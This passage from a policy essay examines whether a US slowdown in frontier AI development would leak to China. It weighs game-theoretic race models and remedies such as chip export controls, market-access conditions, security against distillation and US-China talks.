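*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that could build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically important tasks. Each country chooses once between racing and pausing. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A country that paused can still win, and its AI is safe.

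A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. A country then pauses even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ 0.85 × (e^B − 1) × q ÷ 0.15 − 1

Here q is its chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps against a paused rival, and is smaller when success is more uncertain. The formula gives these thresholds for a fairly predictable race (B = 1.5):

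| Country | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals (50% chance of winning) | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Leader (88%) | Any C | C of at least 1.4 |
| Follower (12%) | C of at least 3.6 | C of at least 16.4 |

If C is between 3.6 and 16.4, the follower races when the leader races and pauses when the leader pauses. An American pause would then lead China to pause too, without a treaty, which is the opposite of leakage. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Even then, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because the paused leader still wins 62% of the time.

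A country that had really stopped seems unlikely to win so often, so the model fits a country that slows down for safety better than one that obeys a moratorium. The model also leaves out what happens after somebody wins, when the loser might still build its own superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

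*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily. A disaster can happen only when the more capable company has moved ahead of what is safe, and it ends both companies' profits.

The outcome depends on how high the risk is compared with two cutoffs:

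lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of AI development. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies can't sustain a safe pace because each gains by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a company that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

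In one example, the risk is 0.9 and the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the slowdown earns the leader 1.5% less than racing from the start, so the leader rejects it. The leader would slow down if it could count on the rival to do the same after catching up. Because the 1.5% difference is small, a small change in trust could change the outcome.

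But for companies to keep to a safe pace in this model, the leader has to give up its lead. It waits for the other company to catch up, and then they advance together. Johnson and Bessent would presumably call that losing the race. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help, and Amodei's plan includes such evaluators.

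Both papers find that restraint can be in a rival's own interest if the rival fears a catastrophe enough. Both also assume that neither side is inherently more careless than the other, so they test whether a rival would speed up but not whether its development would be more dangerous.

### Which assumptions change the sign?

The results of Gan's simulation depend most on what ends the danger. If the first country to finish protects everyone, a leader that slows down late does harm by postponing that protection. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the follower goes through its most dangerous stretch whatever the leader does. In that case, global risk is 99% under the risk ceiling, the same as with no rule, and 97% under the lag. The slowest rule becomes the best, at 67%, partly because it gives the follower more time to learn about safety. The first assumption is doubtful, because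 the country that finishes first might be unable or unwilling to control what its rival builds.

The result also depends on whose AI can cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI matters, so a leader that slows down reduces the risk until its rival passes it. In Gan's model, a follower is dangerous even while it is behind, so its own safety knowledge matters. When the danger lasts until both countries finish, a 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 94% risk if the follower learns safety half as fast as the leader. The risk falls to 62% if the follower learns equally fast, and to 47% if it learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

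The rival's response can also reverse the result. A follower that fears a catastrophe enough may copy a pause, while one that mainly wants to win may cut its precautions to overtake, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. None of these models includes a follower that gains customers, chips or researchers because the leader slows down. Adding this gain to Gan's model would shorten the time the leader can safely pause, and a large enough gain could make a pause raise global risk instead of reducing it.

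## Which measures reduce leakage, and at what cost?

Leakage from a slowdown depends partly on what else the government does. It could hold foreign developers to the same conditions, restrict their access to chips, protect domestic models from copying, or persuade the other country to slow down too. A cost-benefit analysis should therefore compare packages of measures, because a slowdown that raises global risk by itself may lower it when combined with other measures. Those measures also have costs, and some undermine one another.

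### Conditions on market access

The closest AI equivalent of the EU's border charge on carbon would be a rule that no company, American or foreign, could sell a frontier model in the United States unless the model was trained within American limits. American customers then couldn't switch to a rival that ignored the limits, and a developer would gain little by training abroad and selling back to America.

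In 2026 the United States did nearly the opposite. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration created what amounted to a secret licensing system for frontier models but exempted Chinese open-weight models. This is like taxing the carbon from domestic steelworks while exempting imported steel. The administration had considered acting against the Chinese models, and American technology companies objected. OpenAI, meanwhile, agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

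The exemption would be hard to close. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to make a sale that officials could block. Officials could forbid American cloud companies from hosting models that break the rules, which would affect many businesses. But anyone could still download the weights and run them privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. A developer that earns little from American customers would also have little reason to change how it trains.

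In models of carbon leakage, border adjustments cut leakage by about a third. Nobody has tested the idea for AI, where enforcement would be harder. Testers can measure what a finished model can do, but they would need a foreign company's records to learn how fast it developed the model. American users would also lose some cheap models, and China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports in response to American tariffs (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

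### Export controls on chips

Chip controls stop foreign developers from buying the chips that a slowdown frees up. They also limit displacement, because extra revenue is of little use to a rival that can't get more compute.

The United States first loosened its export controls. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved Nvidia's more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026), this time for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). By August 2026 it had also relaxed controls on the United Arab Emirates, and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

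In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), tightened the controls again with a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around them by using chips remotely in other countries. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if their chips go to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Shipments to qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt, but the shipper must report them.

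Enforcement has been slow. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, along with six other South-East Asian entities. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December, says officials had reportedly paused the Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted them.

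Rhodium Group also estimated how controls would affect the ratio of compute in America to compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double the ratio in 2027 from six to one to twelve to one. By 2030 the result depends heavily on China's own chipmakers:

| Ratio in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
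|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports the same view among Chinese commentators. The table allows a rough test of this objection. If Chinese production grew quickly under strict controls but slowly under loose ones, the ratio in 2030 would be five to one either way. Strict controls would give America a larger lead for a few years but leave China with a chip industry that America could not cut off.

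If China is determined to make its own chips anyway, strict controls raise the ratio from three to five, or from five to seventeen. This scenario seems more likely because, as FDD notes, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidies when Washington approved the H200. So controls can probably support a slowdown of a year or two, but a government shouldn't count on them for a decade.

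They also cost American chipmakers revenue and make diplomacy harder. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new curbs would test the détente between the two countries.

### Security against theft and distillation

Better security limits diffusion, because rivals get fewer weights, outputs and methods to learn from. The Institute for Progress recommends that defence and intelligence agencies work with CAISI on guidelines for protecting weights, then test them in a government facility. It also wants several agencies to help companies fight distillation. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, says that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories and argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

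Nobody has measured how much such measures would slow Chinese developers. In Gan's simulation, halving diffusion lengthened the leader's pause by about three months, but the simulated follower probably copies more than China does.

Security can make the leakage rate look worse even while it slows the follower. Suppose a leader makes 10 units of progress, and a follower makes 5 units from its own research and 5 by copying half of the leader's progress. If the leader slows to 5 units, the follower's total falls from 10 to 7.5, a leakage rate of −50%. If security halves the copying, the follower makes 7.5 units when the leader goes at full speed and 6.25 when it slows, a leakage rate of −25%. Security slows the follower in both cases, but an analyst who ranked packages by their leakage rates would choose the one without it, so the comparison should use global risk.

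Secrecy may also make foreign development more dangerous by keeping safety methods from developers who need them. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their AI alignment and control research. It says it could make sense for America to publish some safety practices even if China doesn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers could build them into their open-weight models. Some of that research would also make those models more useful.

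### Exemptions and rules that lapse

European governments gave free permits to industries that might otherwise have moved. A pacing rule could similarly exempt activities that could easily move abroad. Running finished models for customers is easier to move than frontier training, so a rule could limit research and training but not sales. Companies would keep most of their customers, and the public would keep the benefits of existing AI.

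An exemption helps only if the activity's leakage rate is above its own break-even rate. Otherwise the government gives up more safety at home than it gains abroad. Exemptions also create loopholes. A company could describe research as product development, much as Ethereum miners switched their chips to other currencies. And if sales continue, rivals will still have model outputs to distil.

A government could also let its rule lapse if rivals haven't matched it by a certain date. A rival that benefits from the slowdown would then have a reason to join it, and companies would be less likely to build data centres abroad to escape a rule that might soon end. The weakness is that such a condition can become an excuse for dropping the rule. Some American companies' safety pledges now depend on what competitors do, and a competitor is nearly always doing something that a company could cite as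 a reason to abandon its pledge.

Someone also has to verify whether the rival has slowed down. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the science of verification is still "nascent" and that it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

### How could America get China to slow down too?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual slowdown. The obvious target is China's supply of chips and compute, where America has the most to withhold.

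On this reasoning, chip controls would work best as a bargaining tool. Beijing has a reason to slow down if it expects the controls to tighten when it races and loosen when it doesn't, but permanent controls give it no such reason. However, America would have to offer looser controls, which would help China catch up, and American politicians who fear losing the lead would probably reject that. The threat would also weaken as China made more of its own chips.

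Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, which the project calls Plan A. If talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence, Plan B is for America to resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

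Plan B's opening pause is a commitment that lapses, which limits the damage if China takes advantage of it. But with a lead of perhaps six to nine months, America could not negotiate for long. The outcome also depends on how Beijing interprets the pause. It might see a sacrifice made in good faith or a chance to overtake, and there is no good precedent for judging which is more likely. If the talks succeeded, each country would have to keep checking on the other, and in Gan's simulation the burden of doing so eventually outweighs the benefits of cooperation.

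### Low-regret steps

The Institute for Progress does not call for a slowdown now. It proposes 23 preparatory measures that should be useful even if the danger from automated AI research turns out to be small. They have to meet five criteria:

- They target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely.
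- They don't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

The fourth criterion is in effect a test for leakage. The recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, better intelligence on foreign AI, tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. If automated research later passed a danger threshold, companies would move people and compute from that research to safety work or to serving customers.

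These steps would make a later slowdown leak less, but most of them do little about the danger in the meantime. The plan also includes extending America's lead. America can do this without speeding up its own research, by denying China equipment or preventing distillation. More electricity and data centres, which the institute also wants, could speed up that research unless a limit on it were already in place. A reader of a summary on the blog Noahpinion by Fist and Khan, two of the institute's staff, objected that extending the lead conflicts with pacing because it presumably means pushing ahead with more capable models, but this applies to only some of the measures.

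### What the September talks produced

On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes him, points out that this reason would no longer hold if China agreed to cooperate.

Twelve days later, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). The talks did not cover chip controls (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so neither side was yet offering to trade chips for restraint.

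Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to set up the incident channel and hold an AI dialogue in November. They made no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered, or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). In the same article, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

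A hotline doesn't slow AI development, so it has no direct effect on leakage. It might still help later, because a government that learns of serious accidents in the other country may take the danger in its own laboratories more seriously. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Coordination on safety is a much smaller commitment than a slowdown, but the US still gave the clearest public refusal that month.

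### Is pacing a form of containment?

Many Chinese commentators think that American calls for pacing are meant to hold China back. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), from the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Qi notes that Amodei also asked in his essay for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

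The objection has some merit. A leader that slows slightly while restricting its rival's access to chips may well keep or even extend its lead, and Amodei openly wants America to stay ahead. Ma's prediction was also fairly close, since Anthropic's six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only days in Lifland's simulation.

One reply is that a policy can serve American interests and still make China safer. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than it fears Chinese companies, and that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to want American developers to slow down. Leicht and Singer add that China's hostile reaction probably reflects current rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in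 their own models.

Chinese state television has set two conditions for talks. The two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and America should first prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks America has mostly met the second condition, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. That judgment is too generous while the federal licensing system remains secret. Publishing the system's terms would be an easy way to answer the charge that America is trying to contain China, though a binding limit on American developers would be more convincing.

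### The same rule, alone and in a package

Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit companies to using 15% of their compute to improve models shows how combining measures can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. An analyst might think AI would be much more dangerous if Chinese developers reached the frontier first.

| | The cap alone | The cap with chip controls, security and a lapse clause |
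|---|---|---|
| Chinese compute | Grows through purchases, rentals and smuggling | Grows more slowly until China makes enough chips itself |
| Customers who switch | Their money buys Chinese developers more compute | Their money buys less compute |
| Copying | Continues, with less to copy over time | Becomes harder as well |
| If China keeps racing | America probably loses its lead | The cap loosens before that happens |
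| Likely verdict | Fails | Passes if the controls hold and testers notice in time |

Chip controls make the largest difference. If each country's compute is divided among its laboratories as in Parrack's estimate, a six-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute would give a leading American laboratory under the cap about half as much compute for research as its Chinese rival, and a twelve-to-one ratio would give it slightly more than its rival. Both ratios are Rhodium's for 2027.

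The analyst also has to count the package's drawbacks, including lost chip sales, weaker relations with China and the work of monitoring it. If the government would enforce chip controls anyway, the analyst has to include their benefits in the forecast without the cap. The package then has to do better than chip controls alone, which would leave America further ahead but would not reduce the danger from its own laboratories.
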